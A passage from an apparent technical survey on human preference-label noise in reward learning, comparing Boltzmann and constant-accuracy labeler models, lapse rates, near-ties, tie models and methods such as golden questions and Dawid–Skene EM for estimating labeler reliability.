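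### What errors reveal

Under the Boltzmann model, an agent can infer the sizes of the gaps between options from how often a labeler errs. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B in 73% of comparisons and B to C in 95%. The gaps are then about 1/β and 3/β, so C lies three times as far below B as A lies above it. If the agent must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, it should choose B, because the coin toss is equally likely to gain 1/β or lose 3/β. A labeler with a constant accuracy of 0.8 would be right 80% of the time on both pairs, so the agent would learn the order of the three options but not whether to gamble. The same is true of a labeler who never errs. Kaufmann and colleagues also observe that a noisy labeler can reveal more than a perfectly reliable one.

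Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. They defined a preference curve over the numbers from −10 to 10, with a tall, narrow peak on one side and a low, broad one on the other. A simulated labeler compared 32,768 random pairs of numbers, choosing each number with probability proportional to the curve's height there. A small neural network trained on the comparisons alone recovered the shape of the curve, including the relative heights of the peaks. The simulated labeler followed exactly the rule assumed in training the network, so the result shows what information the comparisons contain when the model of the labeler is correct.

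Comparisons can also partly test the model, since the odds must multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C with odds of 4 to 1 each, A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. A labeler with a constant accuracy of 0.8 prefers A to C only 80% of the time, and no assignment of values can reproduce all three rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model only if the odds for every pair are a ratio of two numbers, one for each option. When the data don't fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to frequently compared pairs.

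For the constant-accuracy labeler, if all three pairs are equally common, the closest Boltzmann model predicts 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C. It spaces the three options evenly, although the labels contain no information about distance. A learner that takes errors as evidence that options are close in value will infer sizes for the gaps even when the errors come from distraction and are unrelated to the gaps.

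A labeler's average accuracy doesn't show which of the two noise models fits. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, a 2024 paper on choosing which questions to ask, tuned β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. The simulated labeler's errors fall mostly on pairs whose rewards are close. A labeler with a fixed consistency rate of 0.95 would have the same average accuracy but would be equally likely to err on every pair.

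### When one option always wins

If a labeler prefers A to B in nine comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting value of βg is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the labeler prefers A in all ten, no finite value fits best, because the probability of those labels, σ(βg)¹⁰, keeps rising towards 1 as βg grows. It is 0.04 when βg is 1, 0.62 when βg is 3 and 0.94 when βg is 5. Unless something else stops it, training will keep pushing the values of A and B further apart. The fixed-consistency model doesn't have this problem, because ten unanimous labels only make the learner more certain that A ranks above B.

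Unanimous records are normal in practice, since most datasets contain a single judgement per pair. A neural network can't set every score gap separately, but training on these records still pushes the gaps wider. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the score gaps in Bradley–Terry reward models grow excessively while the predicted preferences drift towards certainty. It adds a training term to limit the gaps.

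The problem is more damaging in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO measures an answer's value by how much training has raised its log-probability. An infinite gap then means reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero. A penalty is supposed to keep the trained model close to the original, but according to an argument reported in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the penalty has no effect in DPO when preferences are nearly unanimous. The alternative described there, identity preference optimization, uses a squared loss with a finite target for the gap, 1/(2τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty.

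A simpler remedy is a prior that favours small gaps. With a normal prior on βg, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, ten wins out of ten give a fitted βg of about 2.7, and a hundred out of a hundred give 4.5. Both estimates are reasonable, but they depend on the prior as much as on the labeler.

It also helps to compare options that are fairly close in reward, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends, because the conversion from probabilities to reward gaps becomes unstable when one option is almost certain to win. A win rate of 99% means a βg of 4.6 and one of 99.9% means 6.9, but telling these rates apart reliably takes thousands of comparisons.

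### Adding lapses

A pure Boltzmann labeler almost never errs on an obvious question, and real people do. The standard correction is a lapse rate λ, the probability that the labeler ignores the options and answers at random:

P(better option) = (1 − λ)σ(βg) + λ/2

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which gives the variant with 10% random answers mentioned earlier. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error that does not shrink to zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme. They assumed the 10% rate rather than measuring it, though they list it among several changes that had helped in early experiments. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically took three to five seconds to answer.

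The formula includes both models. With λ = 0, it is the pure Boltzmann model. As β goes to infinity, σ(βg) approaches 1 for any positive gap, so the probability approaches a fixed consistency rate, C = 1 − λ/2, whatever the size of the gap. A C of 0.8, for example, corresponds to a λ of 0.4. The only exception is an exact tie, where the odds are even for any β.

| Value gap in points | λ = 0, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β infinite |
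|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.8 |
| 1,010 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.8 |

When there are two options, reversing a fixed share of the answers is equivalent to making twice that share random. With a flip rate of ε, the earlier formula for reversed answers gives the better option a probability of ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βg) of winning. This is the lapse formula with λ = 2ε, because half of all random answers are correct. Christiano and colleagues' assumption of 10% random answers is therefore the same as assuming 5% reversed ones, and no number of two-way comparisons could distinguish them. The equivalence doesn't hold with four options, because a random answer is then correct only a quarter of the time, so a λ of 0.1 limits accuracy to 92.5%.

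The same limit works for yes/no labels if the reference value lies between the values of the best actions and the next best. As β grows, the labeler comes to approve of every optimal action and no others, except during lapses. This limit is Griffith and colleagues' labeler with C = 1 − λ/2. Cui and Niekum's softmax formula reaches it only where a single action is optimal.

Including a lapse rate λ in the model limits how much one careless answer changes the learner's estimates. Suppose βg is 10 and the labeler picks the worse option. The pure Boltzmann model gives this choice a probability of 0.00005, so a learner using it would revise its estimates drastically to fit one mistake. With λ at 0.1, the probability is 0.05, and inattention can explain the answer without such a large revision.

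However, adding lapses to the model does not stop the fitted gap from growing without limit, and can make this happen sooner. With a lapse rate λ of 0.1, no finite gap can produce a win rate of 95% or more. If A beats B in 97 comparisons out of 100, the pure Boltzmann model fits a βg of 3.5, while the best fit at this lapse rate is infinite. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large weights in their networks, which does restrain the gaps.

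## Near-ties and several optimal actions under each model

The noise model determines how many labels a learner needs to tell two options apart. Suppose a labeler compares the same two options n times, each answer is independently correct with probability p, and the learner goes with the majority. On average a share p of the answers is correct, so the majority is wrong only if the actual share falls short of p by at least p − 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of such a shortfall to

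exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²)

Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²)

With δ at 0.05, a labeler with a constant accuracy of 0.8 needs to answer 17 times. A Boltzmann labeler facing a near-tie with βg = 0.1 is right 52.5% of the time and needs to answer about 2,400 times.

| βg | Comparisons needed, Boltzmann model | Comparisons needed at a constant 0.8 |
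|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 17 |
| 1 | 29 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 7 | 17 |

The bound overestimates the number of comparisons needed. Direct calculation gives 7 at a constant rate of 0.8 and about 1,080 for the near-tie, but the ratio is still around 150. For small gaps, p − 1/2 is roughly βg/4, so n is roughly 8 ln(1/δ)/(βg)², and halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons.

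Computer scientists study the constant-accuracy case under the name "noisy sorting". *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) assumes that the stronger of two items wins with a probability that exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin, which rules out hard near-ties.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, ask whether a learner can predict which of two options is truly better from a reasonable number of noisy comparisons. When every answer has the same chance of being flipped, efficient algorithms exist. When the chance of a flip approaches one half as the options get closer in value, as it does in the Boltzmann model and in Thurstone's, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed for every source of pairs, because a source might supply only near-ties. Ge and colleagues recover the guarantee by assuming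 that near-ties are rare enough, or by letting the learner choose which pairs to ask about. Their measure of error counts a wrongly ordered near-tie as heavily as any other mistake.

### Overconfidence on near-ties

Suppose the labeler follows the Boltzmann model with βg = 0.1, but the learner assumes a constant accuracy of 0.8. The learner then multiplies the odds that an option is better by four for each net vote in its favor. After 100 comparisons, the better option leads by 5 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the lead depends mostly on chance. A lead of 4 votes makes the learner 99.6% confident that the leading option is better. The worse option has a lead at least that large about 21% of the time, which leaves the learner almost certain of the wrong answer.

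A learner that fits a Boltzmann model to the same votes avoids this. If the vote is 52 to 48, it estimates βg at 0.08 with a standard error of 0.2, so it treats the options as close and the better one as uncertain.

The mistake usually does little harm. With β at 0.5 per point, a βg of 0.1 is a gap of 0.2 points, so the agent loses only 0.2 points by choosing the worse option. A mistake at a larger gap loses more, but the majority is less likely to make one. For a Boltzmann labeler with this β, the average loss from following the majority of 100 comparisons peaks at 0.07 points, when the gap is about 0.3 points.

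A wrong choice in a near-tie can still matter. An agent that returns to the same state a thousand times loses 0.2 points each time, or 200 in total. Advise also combines the labels with what the agent has learned from rewards, so if the labels favour the worse move by 256 to 1, the agent's own experience must favour the better one by the same odds before the agent is equally likely to choose either. And the gap in a near-tie is small relative to 1/β, but it can be large in points. For a very careless labeler, with a β of 0.0001 per point, the choice between the pellet and the ghost in the earlier Pac-Man example is a near-tie with a βg of about 0.1, even though the two differ by 1,010 points.

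### Slips on obvious questions

The opposite mismatch, a Boltzmann learner with a labeler who errs at a constant rate, causes estimation errors when the gap is wide. At βg = 5, the Boltzmann model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.007, but a labeler with a constant accuracy of 0.8 answers wrongly with a probability of 0.2. If its model has no lapse rate, the learner lowers its estimate of the gap to account for a wrong answer.

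A single wrong answer can greatly lower the fitted βg for a pair, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. If a labeler gives one wrong answer, the fitted βg reaches 5 only with about 148 correct ones.

If a labeler is right 80% of the time on every pair, the βg fitted to any single pair approaches ln 4, or about 1.39, as answers accumulate. The limit is the same for the 2-point gap between moving right and moving left as for the 1,010-point gap between moving right and stepping into the ghost, so the learner would conclude that the two mistakes are equally bad.

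### Three options that no set of values can fit

The inconsistency appears in the comparison between left and the ghost. As in the earlier example of A, B and C, no set of values can reproduce a rate of 80% on all three pairs, and the closest Bradley–Terry model spaces the options evenly.

A result by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows where that compromise comes from. If the data contain every pair equally often, the fitted model reproduces each option's average win rate, apart from a small correction for the usual penalty on large rewards. Right wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other two, which adds up to 1.6. Calling each of the two equal gaps x, in units of 1/β, gives

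σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.6

The solution is x = 0.97, which yields the earlier predictions of 73% for each adjacent pair and 87% for the outer one.

The fitted values are less accurate than these percentages. They put left exactly halfway between right and the ghost, but left is really 2 points below right and 1,008 points above the ghost. An agent using the fitted values would be indifferent between going left and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of going right and a 50% chance of dying. With the true values, it would accept a risk of death of at most about 0.2% to avoid going left.

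The values also depend on how often the designer shows each pair. Pukdee and colleagues showed that training gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the outer pair, right against the ghost, is ten times rarer than the two adjacent pairs, the fitted model predicts 79% for the adjacent pairs and 93% for the outer one. If the outer pair is ten times more common, the predictions are 68% and 81%, even though the labeler behaves identically in both cases.

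A different curve would not necessarily help. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) states that, apart from a degenerate case, no model based on a smooth function of the value difference can represent a constant error rate. This is true of curves that keep rising, such as the logistic curve and Thurstone's, but too strong for curves that level off. The lapse formula with λ = 0.4 levels off at 0.8, so it can match the labeler's answers arbitrarily closely if the fitted values are far enough apart. However, this makes the fitted gaps arbitrarily large, and their sizes are still meaningless.

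Both noise models belong to a broader family, described in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), that assumes only that if i ranks above j, then i is at least as likely as j to be chosen over any third option. For a constant-accuracy labeler, these two probabilities are often equal.

Some plausible labelers satisfy it but fit neither model. In an example from Shah and colleagues, four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise makes a noisy choice based on comfort. The buyer chooses the first car over the second 6 times in 8 and the third over the fourth 5 times in 8. If one number per car explained these choices, the gap between the first and second cars would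 be larger than the gap between the third and fourth, so the first car would beat the third more reliably than the second beats the fourth. But the first beats the third 7 times in 8, and the second beats the fourth every time. Whether two cars are nearly tied for this buyer depends on whether economy or comfort decides the choice.

Shah and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate the win rates in this broader family from almost as few comparisons as in the narrower ones, but the method that achieves this requires an impractical amount of computation. A learner that estimates only win rates also has no values to use when an action's outcome is uncertain.

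### Two equally good actions

In the earlier example of a pellet diagonal to Pac-Man, going up first and going right first are equally good. Suppose a labeler with C = 0.8 knows this and means to approve of both. After ten labels on each move, going up has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" labels, a net count of 6, while going right has seven "right" labels and three "wrong" labels, a net count of 4.

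The one-optimum formula used in Advise turns the difference of two net labels into odds of 4², or 16 to 1. If the other moves have low counts, up gets a probability of 94% and right gets 6%. The difference between the counts is pure chance, and it is not unusual. With ten labels on each move, there is a 78% probability that the formula makes one of the two at least 16 times as likely as the other.

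More labels make this worse, because the counts drift apart at random. The standard deviation of their difference grows from 3.6 after ten labels each to 11 after a hundred, and a difference of 11 would mean odds of about four million to one. Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses it starts with, and these don't include the true one, that both moves are optimal. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) analyses the same effect in biology, where Bayesian methods can give one evolutionary tree a spuriously high probability when the models under comparison are all wrong.

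The formula that judges each action alone assigns a probability of 0.9998 to up being optimal and 0.996 to right being optimal. This is reasonable because the labels are strong evidence for a tie. Under the fixed-consistency model, they are 256 times more likely if both moves are optimal than if only up is. A learner could assign even a modest prior probability to sets of two optimal actions and discover ties while keeping most of the one-optimum formula's advantages.

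An agent that commits to either move loses no points, so the false certainty is harmless in itself. It becomes a problem if a designer uses the agent's confidence to decide when to stop asking for labels, or if the agent's own experience later favours the other move.

The reviewer who called the one-optimum assumption too strong also asked what would happen if a teacher wavered between two optimal actions. Griffith and colleagues replied that actions the teacher labels as optimal eventually become more likely than the rest, "just more slowly". They also supposed that a person would choose one of the optimal actions far more often than the others.

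The reply is right about bad moves. The odds between an optimal move and a bad one depend only on the net counts of those two, so approval of a second optimal move doesn't affect them. It does slow the rise in each optimal move's probability, because the two share the same total. The reply omits that the split between them is random.

It also leaves out teachers who really do waver. Suppose a teacher favours one of the two optimal moves at a time, switches between them at random, and intends to label the other one wrong. Each move then receives a "right" label with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its net count averages zero. A bad move averages −6 after ten labels, so the agent still learns to avoid it. But an unlabelled move also has a count of zero, so on average the two optimal moves look no better than an untested one. Judging each action separately doesn't solve this problem,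 because the contradictory labels are on the same action. The problem wouldn't arise if that formula were used with people who approve of every winning strategy.

The experiments in the 2013 paper tested none of this. A person marked the optimal actions in each state by hand, and Griffith and colleagues broke ties with the 10-point penalty. At a β of 0.5 per point, the penalty makes βg equal to 5, so a Boltzmann labeler would almost never misjudge two actions that would otherwise have tied. For a larger version of their second game, Frogger, which had 33,360 states, they ran the learning algorithm 500 times and treated the action with the highest estimated value in each state as the right one. If two actions were equally good, small estimation errors would have determined which one the simulated teacher approved of.

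Right/wrong labels at a fixed rate also model near-ties poorly. If going up and going right are exactly equal, the labeler approves of each 80% of the time. If going right is worse by a hundredth of a point, its approval rate falls to 20%, which would make the labeler more sensitive than any person could be. The Boltzmann model has no such jump for comparisons, because the probability of preferring the better option rises smoothly from one half as the gap grows.

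### Copies of an option

Boltzmann choice gives equally good options equal probability, so adding near-copies of one option distorts its predictions, as in Pitis's example of the ten paraphrases. A person might be able to walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, with both paths equally good. Adding two near-copies of the right path then lowers the predicted probability of going left from a half to a quarter. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces the principle at issue, that irrelevant alternatives should not matter, to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960.

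*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Each participant chose a path to a goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Among the 37 people who saw one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, significantly below the observed share.

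Bobu and colleagues proposed an alternative model, LESS, which divides each option's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. Each of the three right paths then gets a third of its original weight, so the prediction stays at 47.5%. The observed 41% is consistent with this, but with only 37 people, the copies could still have had a modest effect. LESS also needs a definition of similarity and a scale for it, which a designer has to choose or estimate.

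A labeler comparing A and B isn't shown copies of B, so copies don't affect that choice. They can still affect the values a learner infers from many comparisons. If the labeler follows a Bradley–Terry model, the correct values fit every pair, and adding a copy doesn't change the estimates once there are enough data. Otherwise, no set of values fits every pair, so the learner finds the best overall fit, and a copy changes that fit by adding pairs.

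For example, with right, left and the ghost, both fitted gaps were 0.97 for the labeler with a constant accuracy of 0.8. Suppose a second ghost stands below Pac-Man, so that moving down is exactly as bad as moving up, and the labeler chooses between the two ghosts at random. With equal data on all six pairs, the fitted gap between right and left falls to 0.76 and the gap between left and either ghost rises to 1.05, even though right and left and the labeler's answers about them have not changed.

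Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is vulnerable to near-copies in this way. They demonstrate it with descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which they also prompted to act as three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but adding near-copies moved descriptions that focused on art into first place. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so that near-copies split a weight between them. With these weights, the rewards hardly changed when near-copies were added. They caution that the case study doesn't show how common such copies are in practice.

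*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that near-copies can also change the total probability that a language model trained on the rewards gives to a cluster of similar answers.

### Letting the labeler call a tie

A labeler who can't tell two options apart could report a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of chatbot conversations, in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset put the average gap between the two replies at 0.0027, but the labeler had to choose one.

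The simplest account of such cases is a threshold, a gap in value below which the person can't tell which option is better. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, distinguish this "limit of discernibility" from random error and credit the idea to Luce's work in 1956. If the threshold is 3 points, a person can't distinguish options worth 10 and 8, or 8 and 6, but can distinguish 10 from 6. A learner therefore must not treat "about equal" as "equal", because a chain of such answers can connect options that are clearly different. Adding a threshold to the fixed-consistency model would move the jump in accuracy from a gap of zero to a gap that people might notice.

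Two older models combine ties with the Bradley–Terry formula. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. Rao and Kupper in 1967 assumed that a judge perceives the gap with random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. In the notation used here,

P(better option wins) = σ(βg − α)

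P(worse option wins) = σ(−βg − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson in 1970 wanted to preserve Luce's condition, which fixes the odds of a win for one option against a win for the other at exp(βg). He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(better option wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg) + 2ν exp(−βg/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−βg/2) × P(better option wins)

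The number ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good options tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3 and ν = 1. The table shows the probabilities that the better option wins, that the labeler calls a tie, and that the worse option wins.

| βg | Rao–Kupper: better, tie, worse | Davidson: better, tie, worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
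| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.870, 0.114, 0.016 | 0.668, 0.298, 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.854, 0.140, 0.006 |

The models agree about exact ties but differ about wide gaps, where Davidson's labeler still often declines to choose. This difference affects the common shortcut of discarding the tied pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. The shortcut is harmless under Davidson's model, because the odds among the remaining answers are still exp(βg). Under Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining answers at βg = 1 favour the better option by 4.35 to 1, so the fitted value of βg is 1.47 instead of 1.

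Forcing a choice has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues prove that if labelers follow the Rao–Kupper model and flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers underestimates every gap. With α = ln 3, a true βg of 1 is estimated as 0.77. The shortfall at this α never exceeds 0.51, so it matters most in relative terms for close pairs, whose gaps shrink by about a quarter. If the labelers followed Davidson's model with ν = 1 instead, coin flips would cut every estimated gap exactly in half.

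These results assume that labelers who see a tie choose at random when forced to answer. A person who says "about equal" may still lean towards the better option, and a forced answer would then carry some information. At a βg of 0.1, a learner needs about 1,920 forced answers to order the options with 95% reliability if tied labelers choose at random, and about 1,080 if they follow their leaning. If they can call ties, it needs about 960. A tie button therefore only slightly reduces the number of answers needed, unless labelers would otherwise choose at random. Its larger benefit is that it quickly shows that the options are close. Under the Rao–Kupper model, ten ties in twenty answers make a βg of 3 very unlikely.

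Tie answers also protect against a practice that hides near-ties. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers replace several labelers' judgements of a pair with the majority's choice. A vote of 52 to 48 is then recorded the same way as a vote of 98 to 2, so a Boltzmann learner can't use the vote split to infer the reward gap between the two options.

Near-ties that aren't marked as ties can harm training. Chen and colleagues had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They took the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Translation quality fell when they added the tied pairs to standard DPO training as if they were clear preferences. Versions of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, trained on the same pairs marked as ties, avoided this loss and stayed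 closer to the original model. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that Bradley–Terry training often assigns sizeable reward gaps to tied pairs, while a tie model keeps those gaps near zero.

Chen and colleagues used an automatic score to decide which pairs were tied in their translation experiments, and Liu and colleagues used language models to label ties because few human datasets include them. The benefit of marking near-ties is therefore better established than people's ability to recognise them.

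## Estimating the consistency rate and the rationality coefficient

Many researchers assume a value for C or β. Estimating C from data requires a way to find out how often the labels are wrong. Estimating β also requires a measure of how much better one option is than another.

### Questions with known answers

The most direct method is to ask questions whose answers the experimenter already knows and count the correct responses. A labeler who gets 80 out of 100 right has an estimated C of 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04. The true rate could easily be between 0.72 and 0.88, so the weight of one label, ln(C/(1 − C)), could easily be between 0.94 and 1.99.

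Survey researchers have long hidden such "golden questions" among ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to comparisons of language-model answers. They measure a labeler's effort by a number θ between 0 and 1. In one interpretation, θ is the probability that the labeler pays attention to a question instead of answering at random, so it equals 1 − λ. In the other, θ multiplies the reward gap, so it is a rationality coefficient. In both cases, they estimate θ as the value that makes the observed answers most probable.

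The same score can give very different estimates of θ under the two interpretations. Suppose every golden question has a reward gap of 6, so that a labeler making full effort would be right 99.8% of the time, and a labeler scores 95%. If θ is attention, it is about 0.90. If θ multiplies the gap, it is about 0.49. On an ordinary pair with a gap of 1, this labeler would be right 71% of the time under the first interpretation and 62% under the second.

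Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the task. They select these questions with a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), keeping the pairs for which its predictions are most certain. In most of the six datasets they checked, over 90% of the most certain tenth of predictions matched the human label. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these questions with the usual attention checks from surveys, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary questions than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when annotators were split by their answers to the attention checks, which are easier to spot.

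Questions with obvious answers, which are useful for measuring attention, are bad for measuring β because even a Boltzmann labeler with a fairly low β gets them right. If the gaps g are known, the most informative questions about β have a βg of about 2.4, where the labeler is right 92% of the time. A hundred of them give β to within about 15%. At a βg of 10, a hundred questions would probably produce no errors except lapses, and the score would only show that β is not small.

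If a bonus depends on passing the test, labelers may also do just enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass/fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as the number of golden questions n grows, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed.

### Asking the same question twice

When nobody knows the right answers, an experimenter can repeat some questions and see how often the labeler gives the same answer. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability of agreement is

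A = C² + (1 − C)²

Since 2A − 1 equals (2C − 1)², solving for C gives

C = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

A labeler who agrees with themselves 68% of the time has a C of 0.8. The equation has a second solution, 0.2, because a labeler who is wrong 80% of the time agrees with themselves as often as one who is right 80% of the time.

The estimate is precise only for fairly good labelers. With 100 repeated questions, the standard error is about 0.04 at a C of 0.8 and about 0.25 at 0.55, which is too large to be useful. The estimate is also too high if accuracy varies between questions. For the labeler in the earlier example, who is right 95% of the time in half the states and 65% in the rest, agreement averages 72.5%. The formula then gives a C of 0.84, although the true average is 0.80.

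Stable mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a labeler misunderstands 15% of the questions in the same way each time, and accidentally gives the opposite of their intended answer 5% of the time. Their two answers to a repeated question agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula gives a C of 0.95, but only 81.5% of the labels are correct. Repeating a question reveals only errors that change between repetitions, and a labeler who remembers their first answer will seem even more reliable. Golden questions catch stable mistakes, so a labeler whose golden score is far below their repeated-question estimate probably has a systematic bias.

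Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that repeating questions is better than checking a labeler's answers against an expert's. Many preference questions are near-ties, on which careful people disagree. If the labeler and the expert each prefer the first answer with probability 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a labeler who answers at random. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would require checking 100 to 500 answers to distinguish careful labelers from less careful ones.

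For repeated questions, they write the probability of agreement as

A = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the probability that the labeler treats a question carefully and δ measures how often even a careful labeler fails to repeat a judgment. This formula doesn't depend on how close the options are. But that is because Liu, Wang and colleagues assume δ is small for every pair. This is reasonable if a near-tie means that different people have different, settled preferences. If each person's impression fluctuates, as in Thurstone's account, a careful labeler who prefers the first answer with probability 0.6 will repeat their own choice only 52% of the time. That is exactly how often they agree with the expert, so repetition has no advantage.

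### Comparing several labelers

With three labelers, it is possible to estimate each one's C without known answers or repeated questions. Call their consistency rates C₁, C₂ and C₃, and let A₁₂ be the rate at which the first two agree. If their errors are independent,

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1)

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Combining the three equations gives

(2C₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1)

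If the first labeler agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66% of the time, while the second and third agree 62% of the time, then C₁ is 0.9. Two labelers are not enough to estimate C₁, because their agreement rate determines only the product (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1).

In practice, each labeler usually answers only some of the questions. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method in 1979 that handles this case, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts with a guess for each labeler's accuracy and then alternates between two steps:

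1. In the expectation step, use the current accuracies to calculate the probability of each possible true answer.
2. In the maximisation step, set each labeler's accuracy to the average probability that their labels are correct.

Suppose three labelers judge five actions, every C starts at 0.7, and each action has a prior probability of 0.5 of being optimal.

| Action | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | P(optimal), first round | P(optimal), second round |
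|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In the first round, labeler 1's five labels are correct with probabilities 0.93, 0.93, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, so the new C₁ is their average, 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.71 for labeler 2 and 0.63 for labeler 3. The second round uses these rates, so labeler 3's dissent on actions 3 and 4 gets less weight, and the rates become 0.86, 0.77 and 0.58.

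If the rounds continue, the rates approach 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Labeler 1 was always in the majority, so the method eventually rates this person as infallible from just five labels. A prior on C would prevent this. Starting the rates above 0.5 also selects between C and 1 − C, favoring the solution in which most labelers are usually right.

This method also assumes that labelers make errors independently. If two labelers share a misconception and the third doesn't, the method will rate the two who are wrong as reliable and the third as unreliable.

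*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preferences between language-model answers. Labelers can prefer either answer or call a tie, so each labeler has a three-by-three table of probabilities, with a row for each true preference and a column for each possible label. Unlike a single C, the table can describe someone who calls too many ties. A labeler's reliability score is the average of the table's three probabilities of a correct label.

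The method can unfairly penalise people who happen to get ambiguous pairs, because each labeler's table is the same for every pair. Huang and colleagues' claim that it does not is therefore too strong. Suppose three labelers with an assumed C of 0.8 judge a set of exact ties by tossing coins and can't report a tie. After one round, their estimated rates on these questions fall to about 0.70, although nobody could have done better. However, Huang and colleagues reduce the influence of pairs that divide reliable labelers when they train the language model, which restores some of the information about near-ties.

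### Using the agent's own experience

An agent that learns from rewards can use what it has learned to judge its labelers. Yamagata and colleagues build this into Advise. For each action in each state, their method treats whether the action is optimal as a hidden variable and estimates C by EM. If P₁ is the current probability that the action is optimal, u the number of "right" labels and v the number of "wrong" ones, the update is

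C = (P₁ × u + (1 − P₁) × v)/(u + v)

The probability P₁ combines the labels with the agent's own policy. The estimate of C starts at 0.5, where labels carry no information, so at first P₁ comes entirely from the agent's experience.

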